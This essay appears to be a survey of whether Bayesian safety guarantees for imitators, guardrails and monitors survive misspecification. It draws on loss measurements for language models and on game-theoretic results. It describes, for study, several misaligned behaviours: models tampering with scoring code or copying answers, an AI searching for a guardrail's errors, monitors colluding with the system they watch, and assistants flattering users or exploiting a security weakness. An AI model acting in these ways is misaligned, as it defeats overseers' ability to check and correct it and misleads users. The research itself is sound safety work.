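A guardrail that estimates harm needs a model of its surroundings as well as of a person. michaelcohen also addressed this case, in a side note. He compared two hypotheses, one describing the actual world and the other describing only the world outside the computer, on the condition that the computer's walls don't break. If the walls hold, he argued, both are equally the true model in the sense that matters to a Bayesian learner. The learner can then use the second, which leaves out the machine's own workings.

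The condition costs little if breakages are rare. For any bad event,

$$P(\text{bad}) \leq P(\text{bad} \mid \text{computer intact}) + P(\text{computer breaks})$$

If a theorem limits the first term on the right to 1 per cent and the chance of a break is one in a million, the overall limit is 1.0001 per cent.

Cohen and Hutter give some support for this separation in an argument about a different question, whether a goal-directed part of an imitator would try to reach outside its computer. They point out that engineers take great care to keep a computation from affecting the outside world until it finishes, so an accidental leak is unlikely. They also point out that a model for choosing between actions must evaluate actions that the agent never takes, while the physical world contains only the action it does take. The model must therefore take the agent's choice as an input, whether or not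 the model includes the machine.

But conditioning on the computer staying intact also changes the model's predictions. The model assigns zero probability to a fire that destroys the server room, so it underestimates the danger of any action that might start one. This is a worse problem for a guardrail than for an imitator. The argument also removes only the machine itself from what must be modeled. The model must still cover the rest of the world, including other computers just as large, and theorems about learners predicting equally powerful learners limit how well it can predict them.

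### What a network can express and what training finds

Cohen's arguments show that a hypothesis class could contain the truth, or something that counts as the truth. People who call a large network "close to realizable" often mean more than this. They may mean that its architecture can express the truth, that its prior gives the truth a usable weight, or that training will find the truth, and one of these can hold while another fails.

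Suppose the clerk adds a digital signature to every approval, using a secret 256-bit key. A program that contains the key is only 256 bits longer, so learning it adds at most about 177 nats to the mixture's total log loss. An ideal Bayesian learner would have the key after a few signatures, because no other key fits them. A large network could also express the signing program, but no practical training method would find the key, since anyone who could work it out from the signatures could forge them. Training can therefore miss the truth even when the network can express it and the mixture gives it a usable weight.

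In the discussion under michaelcohen's post, Kosoy argued that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can in principle express any program. Complexity theory rules out learning every program efficiently, but she still thought the learnable class was large. Evan Hubinger replied that if a deceptive model is easier to find in training, it is "cold comfort" that a correct one exists somewhere in the space.

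In Kosoy's view, any effective learning algorithm approximates Bayesian learning, in the sense that the number of examples it needs satisfies a good bound relative to some rich prior. This would include stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss. She admitted that it is hard to prove such a bound for a particular algorithm, or to modify the algorithm to obtain a safety guarantee. Her claim doesn't imply that the prior contains the truth, and she said in the same exchange that realizability should be questioned. Experiments are needed to establish whether language models update as Bayesians.

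Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but he compared it to keeping only the most probable hypothesis. Such a learner has no set of plausible hypotheses, so there is no disagreement among them to trigger a query. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points to stand in for the set, but Hubinger expected their errors to be highly correlated.

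Researchers study the simplicity bias of neural networks to find out what prior the networks have. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes a study in which Mingard and colleagues set the parameters of small, untrained networks at random and checked which Boolean function each one computed. A Boolean function turns several yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. The networks were more likely to compute functions with short descriptions, and the choice of parameter distribution made little difference. By contrast, if all $2^{128}$ Boolean functions of seven inputs were equally likely, two random draws would almost never give the same one. If the regularities in real data also have short descriptions, a prior that favours such functions gives those regularities far more weight than a uniform prior would.

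*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites this line of work as a reason to model advanced AI as an ideal agent whose prior favours short programs, but its analysis assumes that the true environment is in the mixture. Simplicity bias can raise a very small weight to a usable one, but it can't help a hypothesis outside the mixture, which has weight zero.

Simplicity also depends on how it is measured. *Solomonoff induction* points out that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so favours what is simple by its own measure. A network's bias towards simplicity therefore helps only if its measure suits the data. Cohen and colleagues admit a similar problem with programs, because the choice of programming language changes which programs are short, and they see no clear grounds for preferring one language. Untrained networks computing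 Boolean functions are also very different from a trained language model.

### How far language models are from the truth

For language models, researchers can estimate the remaining error directly. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is the average log loss on a body of text. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split this loss into two parts:

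$$L(q) = H + \mathbf{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of the next token given the text so far, and $q$ is the model's prediction. $H$ is the irreducible loss, or floor, that even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the average divergence per token between $p$ and $q$. The best hypothesis the architecture can express is at least as close to the truth as the one training found, so this term is an upper limit on the best hypothesis's gap per step, where each step is one token.

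Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the losses of 77 public models on web text from August 2026, choosing recent text to reduce overlap with the training data. They estimated the floor at 0.3173 nats per byte. The lowest loss, from DeepSeek's V4-Pro base model, was 0.3337. That is 0.0165 nats per byte above the floor, or about 0.08 nats per token, since a token of this text averages about 4.7 bytes.

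The table applies the same conversion to two smaller models, using the central estimate of the floor and the ends of the range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider. The last column uses the central estimate to give the number of tokens after which the accumulated gap reaches 69 nats, the constant for a truth with prior weight $2^{-100}$.

| Model | Loss, nats per byte | Gap per token, floor at 0.317 | Gap per token, floor at 0.260 | Gap per token, floor at 0.334 | Tokens to reach 69 nats |
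|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.915 | 2.81 | 3.08 | 2.73 | 25 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion parameters | 0.446 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 114 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.334 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0 | 900 |

With a gap of 0.001 nats, the drift needed 69,000 steps to overtake the constant. With the best model's gap, it needs about 900 tokens, or a page or two of text. Someone who holds the optimistic view could reply that a weight of $2^{-100}$ is unrealistically generous. For Christiano's trillion-bit models, the constant is so large that the drift would need about nine trillion tokens to overtake it, even with the best model's gap.

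Larger models get closer to realizability. In the public model families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted, the gap shrinks as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents between 0.19 and 0.31. At those rates, halving the gap takes a model 9 to 38 times as large, and reducing it from 0.08 to 0.001 nats per token would take at least a million times as many parameters. More training data would help too, but a gap that follows a power law never reaches zero at any finite size, so the gap summed over an endless run is infinite.

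The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a step. Divergences add up along a sequence, so if the imitator's step is a 300-token email, 0.077 nats per token becomes about 23 nats per step. These figures are also for web text by many writers, whereas the imitation theorem is about one demonstrator. A model that has read thousands of her emails might do better on her than on strangers, though it may well do worse on unusual material. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the disagreement between similar models could be several times higher on chess games, chemical notation and formal proofs than on ordinary text.

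Language models are well calibrated on average. In 45 public models, correcting the predicted probabilities without giving the model any new information lowered the loss by less than 0.34 per cent. But good calibration does not show that a model is close to the truth. A predictor that ignores the context and always assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless as a model of a person.

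### The floor is an estimate

Nobody can measure the floor directly, so researchers usually estimate it by fitting a curve to loss against model size or the amount of training data and reading off the level at which the curve would flatten out. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that a model's loss is always an upper bound on this floor, the entropy of the text, and equals it only with unlimited data and enough capacity. The estimate of how far the floor lies below the measured losses depends on the formula for the curve.

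Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, show how much the estimated floor can depend on the formula. They trained 117 models on computer code and fitted two formulas to the same losses. The standard one, the Chinchilla law, adds a constant, which is the floor, to one term that shrinks with model size and another that shrinks with data. It gave a floor of 0.219. A more flexible formula, the Farseer law, fitted slightly better, with a mean error of 0.82 per cent against 1.03, and gave a floor of zero. In a larger run, their best model had a loss of 0.254, which is 0.035 above the Chinchilla floor and 0.254 above the Farseer floor. The floor of zero is hard to believe, despite the better fit, because it would mean that a good enough model could predict every token of a programmer's code with certainty, including variable names and comments.

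The estimated limit also depends on the choice of model. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) extrapolates the losses of four models on the same collection of web text and gets limits between 0.71 and 0.84 bits per character. The text's entropy doesn't depend on the model used to estimate it, so at least three of these limits are wrong. The highest and lowest differ by about 0.09 nats per character, more than five times the central estimate of DeepSeek's gap per byte.

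Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call uncertainty about the floor their most important limitation. The zero in the table appears because the top of their range for the floor is the lowest loss they measured, and the floor can't be higher than that. It isn't evidence that DeepSeek's model predicts web text perfectly. The figures in the DeepSeek row show that the gap is small compared with that of older models, but they don't establish its size to within a factor of four.

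### How close is close enough

The optimistic view allows for a small gap between a learned model and what it models. Cohen and Hutter argue that training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a human, and no human has ever taken total control over humanity. An imitator that did so and then let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation, whereas an advanced imitator will probably be a good one. On this argument, a good approximation is enough and the target of training is safe, which can't be said of many other ways to build AI.

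But a low average loss is weak evidence about rare behaviour. Suppose a model matches the demonstrator perfectly, except that at each token it has a probability $\varepsilon$ of doing something she would never do. Its divergence per token is $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, which is about $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. A gap of 0.077 nats is therefore compatible with such a departure at one token in 13, and a gap of 0.001 with one in a thousand. The gap would have to be below a billionth of a nat to rule out, by loss alone, departures more frequent than one token in a billion, and that is far smaller than the uncertainty in the floor. Most of the real gap presumably consists of harmless errors about word choice, but the loss alone doesn't show how much.

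An acting system also has to continue from its own earlier outputs, while researchers normally measure loss on text that people wrote. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that as models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters write longer texts, their predictions become more spread out and the quality of the text declines. The larger models accumulated this error at about the same rate as the smaller ones, even though larger models generally have lower losses. A lower loss per token is therefore weak evidence that a system will behave as a person would have over a long run.

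Guarantees that rely on disagreement depend on whether the remaining error shows up as disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with models of the same size that differed only in the random choices made during training, much as Kosoy had suggested. Pooling these models' predictions lowers the loss by an amount that reflects how much they disagree. By this measure, disagreement accounted for only 5 to 15 per cent of the gap, even with the floor at the top of the range. The models share the rest of the error, so comparing them can't reveal it, as Hubinger had expected. Disagreement accounted for a larger share of the gap as model size grew, which favours the optimistic view, although the disagreement itself shrank. A true plausible set with a very small $\alpha$ might contain more varied hypotheses than a few similar networks.

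Cohen and colleagues are more cautious in their paper than Cohen was in his post. They write that realizability is infeasible in many contexts, because a computational model of a person will never match her perfectly. Their theorems don't cover approximate realizability. Cohen and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that if the best approximation in the class rarely produces certain bad events, the imitator will plausibly produce them rarely too. This assumes that the approximation is safe in rare cases, which a low average loss doesn't establish. It also assumes that the approximation stays in the imitator's plausible set, but the proof that the truth stays there doesn't carry over to a hypothesis that is only close to the truth.

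## The view that monitors, overseers and other AI systems make misspecification central

The loss figures for language models measure how well the models predict text whose writers did not know the predictions. An advanced system would also have to predict people and machines that watch it, model it and change their behaviour in response. Researchers who see misspecification as the central problem expect the remaining error to be worst in these predictions. In some cases, a larger hypothesis class would provably not remove that error.

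### A world that contains the learner

Demski and Garrabrant call an agent embedded if it is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it might know the true physics and the starting state of the universe and still be able to work out only a few of the consequences. A Bayesian learner has to work out every consequence that bears on its data, because it can't reweigh a hypothesis without knowing the probability that the hypothesis gave to the latest observation.

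*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an essay introducing infra-Bayesianism, calls a related limit irreflexivity, meaning that an agent can't specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. The essay lists four settings where this matters: the physical world as a whole, an agent whose hardware is part of its environment, an agent that modifies itself, and several agents that model one another. It quotes Kosoy's remark that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". The learner can compute every hypothesis in its class, so it gives probability zero to a world too complex for it to compute.

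The harm from misspecification depends on the environment. Suppose a learner assumes that a sequence comes from a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. If heads and tails alternate, the learner settles on a probability of 1/2 for heads, which is a reasonable approximation. If the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the learner ends each block by giving a probability of about two-thirds to an outcome that won't appear in the next block. An opponent who responds to the learner can do more harm than this fixed sequence, as the essay shows with a betting game.

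Omega, a very good predictor, has two yes-or-no questions. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks him one of the questions, and he can bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. Whichever question Omega asks, Bob gives at least one answer a probability of 1/2 or more, so he expects to gain at least five cents by betting on it, and he does. But Omega knows the answers and how Bob would bet on each question. Bob would be right about both only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, Omega asks a question he will get wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average.

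Bob can't stop his losses by noticing them and reversing his bets, because Omega predicts the reversal too. To describe the game correctly, he needs a hypothesis in which the question depends on the bet he is about to make. An infra-Bayesian learner can decline the bet, since its hypotheses may leave Omega's choice open. Bob could toss a coin after hearing the question. If Omega can't predict the coin, he wins half the time and gains an average of five cents per round. But his beliefs give him no reason to do this, since the bet he prefers looks at least as good to him.

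### An overseer who reacts to the forecast

Suppose an overseer audits one of two departments each day, after a learner publishes its probability for each. To catch people off guard, she audits the department the learner thought less likely, or the first one if the two are equal. The learner therefore always gives the chosen department a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss is at least 0.69 nats every day. Her choice is certain once the forecast is published, so a true model would have no loss, and the learner's whole loss counts as divergence from the truth.

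The error bound for mixtures rules out realizability, because it implies that her rule can't be in the class. If her rule had a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, the mixture's total divergence could never exceed 69 nats, but it would pass that figure on day 101. The same argument works for any positive weight. Enlarging the class doesn't help, because that changes the forecast and she reacts to the new one. Her rule looks simple, but a hypothesis that describes it has to compute the learner's forecast, which is an average over all the hypotheses, including itself.

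Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road while its builders, who will see the map, intend to prove it wrong. The map is part of the world, so it affects which road they build.

Most overseers are less contrary. If the first department's chance of an audit falls smoothly as the forecast for it rises, some forecast is correct. For example, if a forecast of $q$ makes the chance 0.9 − 0.8$q$, then a forecast of 0.5 produces a chance of 0.5. A learner that only tracks how often the overseer audits each department would settle near that forecast.

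Cohen and colleagues' imitator has no special difficulty with an overseer who reacts to its past actions, because each of its hypotheses takes the whole history as input. A clerk who becomes stricter after seeing the imitator approve a bad request is still following one rule. The difficulty arises if she reacts to the imitator's current calculations, such as a query probability shown on her screen or a tool's reading of its internal state. Adding the current reading to the history doesn't help, because the imitator needs its hypotheses' predictions before it can compute that reading. A designer could hide such readings from the clerk, but a careful overseer would want to see them.

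### A monitor as large as the system it watches

Two machines can't both model each other perfectly. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, the essay argues, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would have to contain a perfect model of Bob himself. Demski and Garrabrant describe this obstacle as an infinite loop. If each machine predicts the other by running the other's program, neither program finishes.

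The safety guarantee proposed by Bengio and colleagues requires the guardrail to have a true hypothesis about its surroundings, including the system whose behaviour produces the data. That system doesn't need a true hypothesis about the guardrail, so the guardrail might satisfy realizability if it had much more computing power than the system. But then checking an action would take more computation than choosing it. If the two have equal computing power, the guardrail can't run the system's full calculation and still have capacity left to compare it with other hypotheses.

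If the system is the better predictor, the guardrail is in Bob's position. Suppose the guardrail misses 1 per cent of harmful actions, and a system with a harmful aim can choose among 500 variants of its plan. If the guardrail's mistakes on these variants are independent, the chance that at least one variant gets through is 99.3 per cent. A system that can predict the mistakes will propose a variant that gets through. A low average error therefore gives little protection against a system that searches for the errors. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises for it.

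AI agents already investigate the systems that judge them. During evaluations, some language models have looked for the code that scores their work, then tampered with it or copied the answer it checks against.

### An overseer amplified by AI

An overseer who is much less capable than the system she supervises may not understand what it proposes. Demski and Garrabrant use the example of an adult helping a toddler. The adult has to be more capable than the toddler to be useful, but this makes the toddler a poor supervisor. Researchers have therefore proposed giving overseers AI assistance.

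In iterated distillation and amplification, a model first learns to imitate a person. In the amplification step, the person answers harder questions with the help of several copies of that model. In the distillation step, a new model learns to imitate the person and the copies working together. In the next round, the person works with copies of the new model.

An imitator can have more computing power than one person uses, but a growing team eventually uses more than the imitator has. Suppose reproducing the person's answer exactly takes one unit of computing, and in each round she consults ten copies of the latest imitator. Reproducing the first team's answer call by call takes 11 units, the second team's 111, and the sixth team's 1,111,111. A learner with 1,000 units can run an exact model of the first two teams but not of the third. A shortcut might give the same answers with less computing,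 and distillation relies on finding good approximate shortcuts, but nothing guarantees that an exact one exists.

Errors can also build up over repeated distillations. Suppose each distillation introduces a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, and one dangerous answer from an assistant is enough to make the team's answer dangerous. In the worst case, the risk is 11 in a million after the second distillation and about 11 per cent after the sixth. The person may catch some of these answers, so the real risk could be far lower.

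While the truth is still in the class, a designer can compensate by treating the rounds as one long run and lowering the plausibility threshold $\alpha$, which makes the imitator ask more often. But $\alpha$ has to be below the truth's prior weight. Once the class no longer contains a correct model of the team, that weight is zero and no positive threshold is low enough. The overseer is then hardest to model when she has enough help to supervise a capable system.

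### Why enlarging the class may not help

When there is one learner and the world does not react to its beliefs, realizability may be unrealistic, but it is at least consistent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it can be inconsistent when there are several learners. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best policies of learners who use that class.

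Suppose A and B each have a class of policies that the other might follow. A works out its best policy against the mixture over its class. If that policy is not in B's class, B's model of A is misspecified. Adding it to B's class changes B's mixture, so B's best policy may change and fall outside A's class. Adding B's new policy to A's class may in turn change A's best policy.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of a class of policies that contains the best response to any mixture of its members. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both do better if both cooperate, but each gains in any one round by defecting. For each time $t$, the class contains a policy that cooperates until $t$ or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. It also contains the version with no time limit, which never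 defects first. Against any mixture of these, the best policy is to cooperate until the other player's defection seems close enough, then defect for good, which is also a policy in the class.

Once the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, it no longer contains the best policy. Someone who thinks she may be facing tit-for-tat can have reason to restore cooperation by cooperating again after a defection, which no policy in the original class ever does.

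When the classes do contain the truth, Bayesian learning has a strong guarantee. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each gives positive prior weight, however small, to the others' actual policies. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount by changing policy alone. The error bound for mixtures also allows a tiny prior weight.

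Later work showed how hard it is to satisfy that condition. John Nachbar proved (1997, 2005) that in many repeated games the players' beliefs can't have three properties together: the players learn to predict each other whenever each uses a policy the other considers possible, the sets of policies they consider possible are rich, and those sets contain the players' own best responses. Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) found games in which perfectly rational players who don't know each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a prediction, the opponent learns something from the action and changes course, so the prediction fails.

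These results concern players who all optimise and learn. They don't rule out the possibility that a monitor could correctly model a system that doesn't correctly model the monitor. But they show that "use a richer hypothesis class" can be bad advice when the other system is learning too.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Leike and colleagues found a large class that contains its own best responses. They use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each question names a program $T$, an input $x$ and a probability $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. Let $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ be the true probability of that output when $T$ can use the oracle $O$. The oracle has to satisfy two conditions:

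$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1, \qquad \lambda_T^O(0\mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

Here $O(T,x,p)$ is the probability that the oracle answers yes. If the true probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom removes the paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. But if it answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and both conditions hold.

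The class now consists of every environment that a program can compute with the oracle's help. The Bayesian mixture over this class can be computed the same way, and so can the best policy against that mixture. To choose between two actions whose values $V_a$ and $V_b$ lie between 0 and 1, the agent takes a program that outputs 1 with probability $(V_a - V_b + 1)/2$ and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2. A yes means that $a$ is at least as good as $b$, and a no means that $b$ is at least as good as $a$. When the values are equal, the choice may be random, which does no harm. A's best policy is therefore in B's class from the start, and vice versa.

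This is consistent with the audit example, because the overseer there compares the forecast with 1/2 exactly and has a fixed rule for ties. A program in the reflective class must use the oracle for that comparison, and the oracle may answer at random when the forecast is exactly 1/2. An overseer who used the oracle would audit each department half the time, so a forecast of 1/2 would be correct. The construction solves the problem for worlds in which every agent reasons with the same oracle, but a real overseer can read a printed number without one.

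No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce provisional answers that eventually converge to the right ones, though nobody can tell when they are close enough. At stage $k$, the program fills in a table of answers to the first $k$ questions, with each answer a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs each program in those questions for $k$ steps, checks that the table is consistent, and refines it at the next stage. If no refinement is consistent, it backtracks. At stage 10 there are already about $10^{30}$ possible tables.

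The 2016 construction covers programs with two possible outputs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends it to any finite number of outputs and proves that a limit-computable oracle still exists. The search again refines tables of provisional answers. After stage $k$, all later changes to an answer add up to less than $2^{-k}$, so an answer strictly between 0 and 1 can't drift all the way to 0 or 1. The extension makes the theory apply more directly to agents with more than two actions, but the oracle's answers can still be computed only in the limit.

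### A grain of truth does not make agents explore

Even with the oracle, Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result requires every agent to know what game it is playing and that the others are Bayesian. Leike and colleagues show how convergence can fail without this knowledge. In their example, two agents repeatedly choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the second wins only 1/3 of the rounds. It could win every round by playing the opposite of the first's pattern.

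Each agent keeps its policy because its prior gives high probability to earning nothing forever after any deviation from that policy. Both priors contain the truth, and both agents learn to predict what they observe, but they never learn what would happen if they acted differently.

Leike and colleagues prove convergence for agents that use Thompson sampling instead. Such an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights, follows the best policy for it for a while, then picks again. This randomness makes the agent explore enough to correct false beliefs that an action is harmful. But in Bayesian safety proposals, agents ask for help to avoid such exploration, since a single wrong action may do permanent harm. An imitator or a guardrail can use the same hypothesis class without the exploration, because its proof needs only a true hypothesis with positive weight, not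 an optimal plan, though it would still need the oracle.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole "universe", which includes both the learner's behaviour and its environment. Realizability then means that the hypothesis class contains the true universe, including the learner. To get such a class, Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles, so their solution has the same computability problem.

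The change matters when agents resemble one another, for instance because they are copies of the same base model. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives it more weight. The learner then treats its own choice as evidence about what the other agent will choose.

Suppose in the prisoner's dilemma both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If an agent thinks the other player will make the same choice as itself with probability $s$, it expects $3s$ from cooperating and $s + 5(1-s)$ from defecting, so it expects more from cooperating when $s$ is above 5/7. An agent that treats the other player's choice as independent of its own would always defect.

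Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe is in the class, their agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent follows the best policy according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. They present this as a route to cooperation, but cooperation between a monitor and the system it watches could be a failure of oversight. Their proof does not cover monitors, but a natural application of their argument is that a monitor built from the same base model as the system might treat its own leniency as evidence that the system would cooperate in return. The monitor might therefore be unreliable even if it and the system predicted each other correctly.

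### What a feasible learner can keep

These results don't fully apply to any machine with a fixed computing budget. Such a machine would have to stop searching for an oracle at some point and use provisional answers. To predict its policy exactly, another machine would have to compute those answers and also whatever the first machine computes from them. With the same budget, it might not be able to do both, so the circularity can return. Leike and colleagues take computable approximation as a sign that practical methods may follow. Demski and Garrabrant consider the need for unlimited processing power a major limitation of the approach.

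Exact simulation may not always be necessary, however. In the discussion under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a commenter imagined a learner that has to identify an unknown function on networks of points. The two hypotheses are that the function gives the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another, and that it gives the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks in general. But the learner can tell them apart with a single question, by asking about a network of $n$ points in which every pair is connected. The answer is $n$ under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second.

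A reply accepted the example but called it contrived. It argued that people must be able to specify a usable class and a machine must feasibly be able to learn it, and that it is extremely implausible for such a class to also contain an exact description of the universe. This is a good argument against exact realizability in the whole world, but it doesn't establish how large the gap per step would be. The clique example also shows that a hypothesis can be hard to compute in general and still easy to recognise.

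A designer can also make some parts of the world easy to predict. If a monitor uses private randomness to inspect each action with a fixed probability of 5 per cent, a few lines of code can describe its rule exactly, and a learner of any size can include that rule in its hypothesis class. But the monitor then can't concentrate its inspections on suspicious actions. This randomness also helps only a learner that has to predict the monitor. A guardrail that has to predict an AI system can't make that system simpler by choosing a simple rule for itself.

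The case that misspecification is central is strongest when overseers react to the learner's current forecasts or when other AI systems search for a guardrail's errors. It is weaker when overseers respond smoothly or at random, because a small hypothesis may then describe them well.

### Language models as misspecified learners

A learner that acts affects the data it sees. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use this in *Epistemic Traps* to explain why language models flatter users, invent facts or deceive. They borrow a concept from economics, the Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. A learner is in this equilibrium if its action is the best one according to some model in its class, possibly a false one, and no other model in the class better fits the data that the action produces.

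In one account of flattery, an assistant can either agree with a user's false statement or correct it, and each action earns approval with some fixed probability. In every model in the assistant's class, the two probabilities add up to 1, as if honesty could gain approval only at the expense of agreement. An assistant that always takes one action learns that action's approval rate correctly, then subtracts it from 1 to infer the rate for the other. The results depend on the true rates.

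| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | An assistant that always agrees thinks correcting would earn | An assistant that always corrects thinks agreeing would earn | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Agrees |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Corrects |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Keeps doing whichever it settled on |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Switches back and forth |

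In the third row, correcting is better, but an assistant that always agrees never collects the data that would show this. Its model predicts the approval it receives with exactly the right probability, so the gap per step on its own data is zero. A small gap on the data a system collects is therefore weak evidence about actions it doesn't take. To make correcting the only stable behaviour, the designer has to reward it more than half the time and reward agreement less than half the time, so a higher reward for correcting is not enough.

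Part of this result comes from a lack of exploration. Xu and colleagues compare their misspecified assistant with one that already knows both approval rates. An assistant with a correct class but no knowledge of the rates could also get stuck if it began by agreeing and never tried anything else.

Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on six language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. In each run, the model saw users' false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, and chose whether to agree with the user or correct them. It then received a score of 0 or 1. They instructed the model to maximise "user satisfaction" and to learn from a history of its ten most recent choices and scores. They tested 100 combinations of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 steps for each.

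As the theory predicted, the models reliably corrected users when correcting was rewarded more than half the time and agreeing less than half. Behaviour varied widely between runs when both rates were high, and the models switched between the two actions most often when both rates were low. These results match the theory, but they might also match a much simpler rule of repeating an action after a reward and changing it after a failure. Such a rule also favours the better-rewarded action and switches most when both rewards are rare. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models' beliefs had the form the theory assumes.

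Another experiment had the models choose between reporting a security weakness for 10 points and exploiting it. An exploit earned 100 points if undetected and lost 100 if caught, so reporting was the better choice whenever the chance of detection exceeded 45 per cent. Xu and colleagues used instructions to give the models different beliefs about that chance. Models told that the risk was below 10 per cent exploited the weakness almost every time, even as detection became certain. Those told that it was above 90 per cent almost never did, even when the true risk was zero. Models told to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10 and 60 per cent exploited the weakness less as the risk rose, though many still exploited it when the risk was above 45 per cent.

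Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on which beliefs an agent can hold. In their theory of deception, the stable behaviours depend on where the range of possible beliefs lies relative to the 45 per cent threshold. If detection is more likely than this threshold, it makes no further difference whether the range includes the true risk. A false but pessimistic model can therefore be safe. Deception can still occur when the agent's class of models contains the truth, if the class also contains optimistic models that the agent never tests. These results weaken the case for simply equating misspecification with danger.

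The experiment is weaker evidence than its near-total effects suggest. The overconfident models were told that they rarely updated their belief, "even after failures", so they may only have been following instructions. A ten-step memory also limited what any of the models could learn. In both experiments, the chances of approval or detection stayed fixed throughout a run, so no overseer or monitor reacted to the model.

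## The view that the main weakness lies in the prior and the training process

Some researchers think the guarantees would be of little practical use even if the true hypothesis were in the class. They doubt that the true hypothesis has enough prior weight compared with deceptive ones, and that any practical training method would keep it among the models considered. Christiano, Hubinger, Kosoy and Cohen argued over both points in the comments under michaelcohen's post.

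### A run in which every decision needs a query

Christiano imagined a learner with $N$ hypotheses about a person whose choices are fully predictable. The hypotheses have equal prior weights, and one of them is correct. The learner faces $N$ decisions, any of which could end in catastrophe. For one decision, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action, and only the correct one predicts something else. For each of the other decisions, all the hypotheses predict the right action except a single wrong one, which is different each time.

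The learner doesn't know which decision is the dangerous one, because in every case one hypothesis disagrees with all the rest. If it routinely sides with the majority, it will eventually go against the true hypothesis. It therefore has to query every time, and most answers eliminate only one hypothesis, so with a thousand hypotheses it may need 999 queries. With $N$ hypotheses, the true one has weight $1/N$ here, so the number of queries grows like $1/w(\text{truth})$. Christiano saw no way to avoid this without using some further fact about the hypotheses.

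The Bayesian mixture's total log loss over the same run is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, because a model that disagrees with all the others usually has too little weight to shift the prediction much. The total loss can therefore be low even with a query at almost every step. Christiano guessed that a correct model of a person has a prior weight below $2^{-10^{14}}$, and nobody could answer the number of queries that such a small weight could require.

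Cohen accepted the example but thought real data would rarely look like it. If the learner's first observation were the paragraph he was writing, he would expect at least half of the models with more weight than the truth to have predicted something else. As long as each observation halves the number of these rivals, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of $1/w(\text{truth})$. He thought this phase would end, if it ended at all, when every remaining rival could predict correctly but erred on purpose. After that, the important quantity is the truth's weight relative to the deceptive hypotheses.

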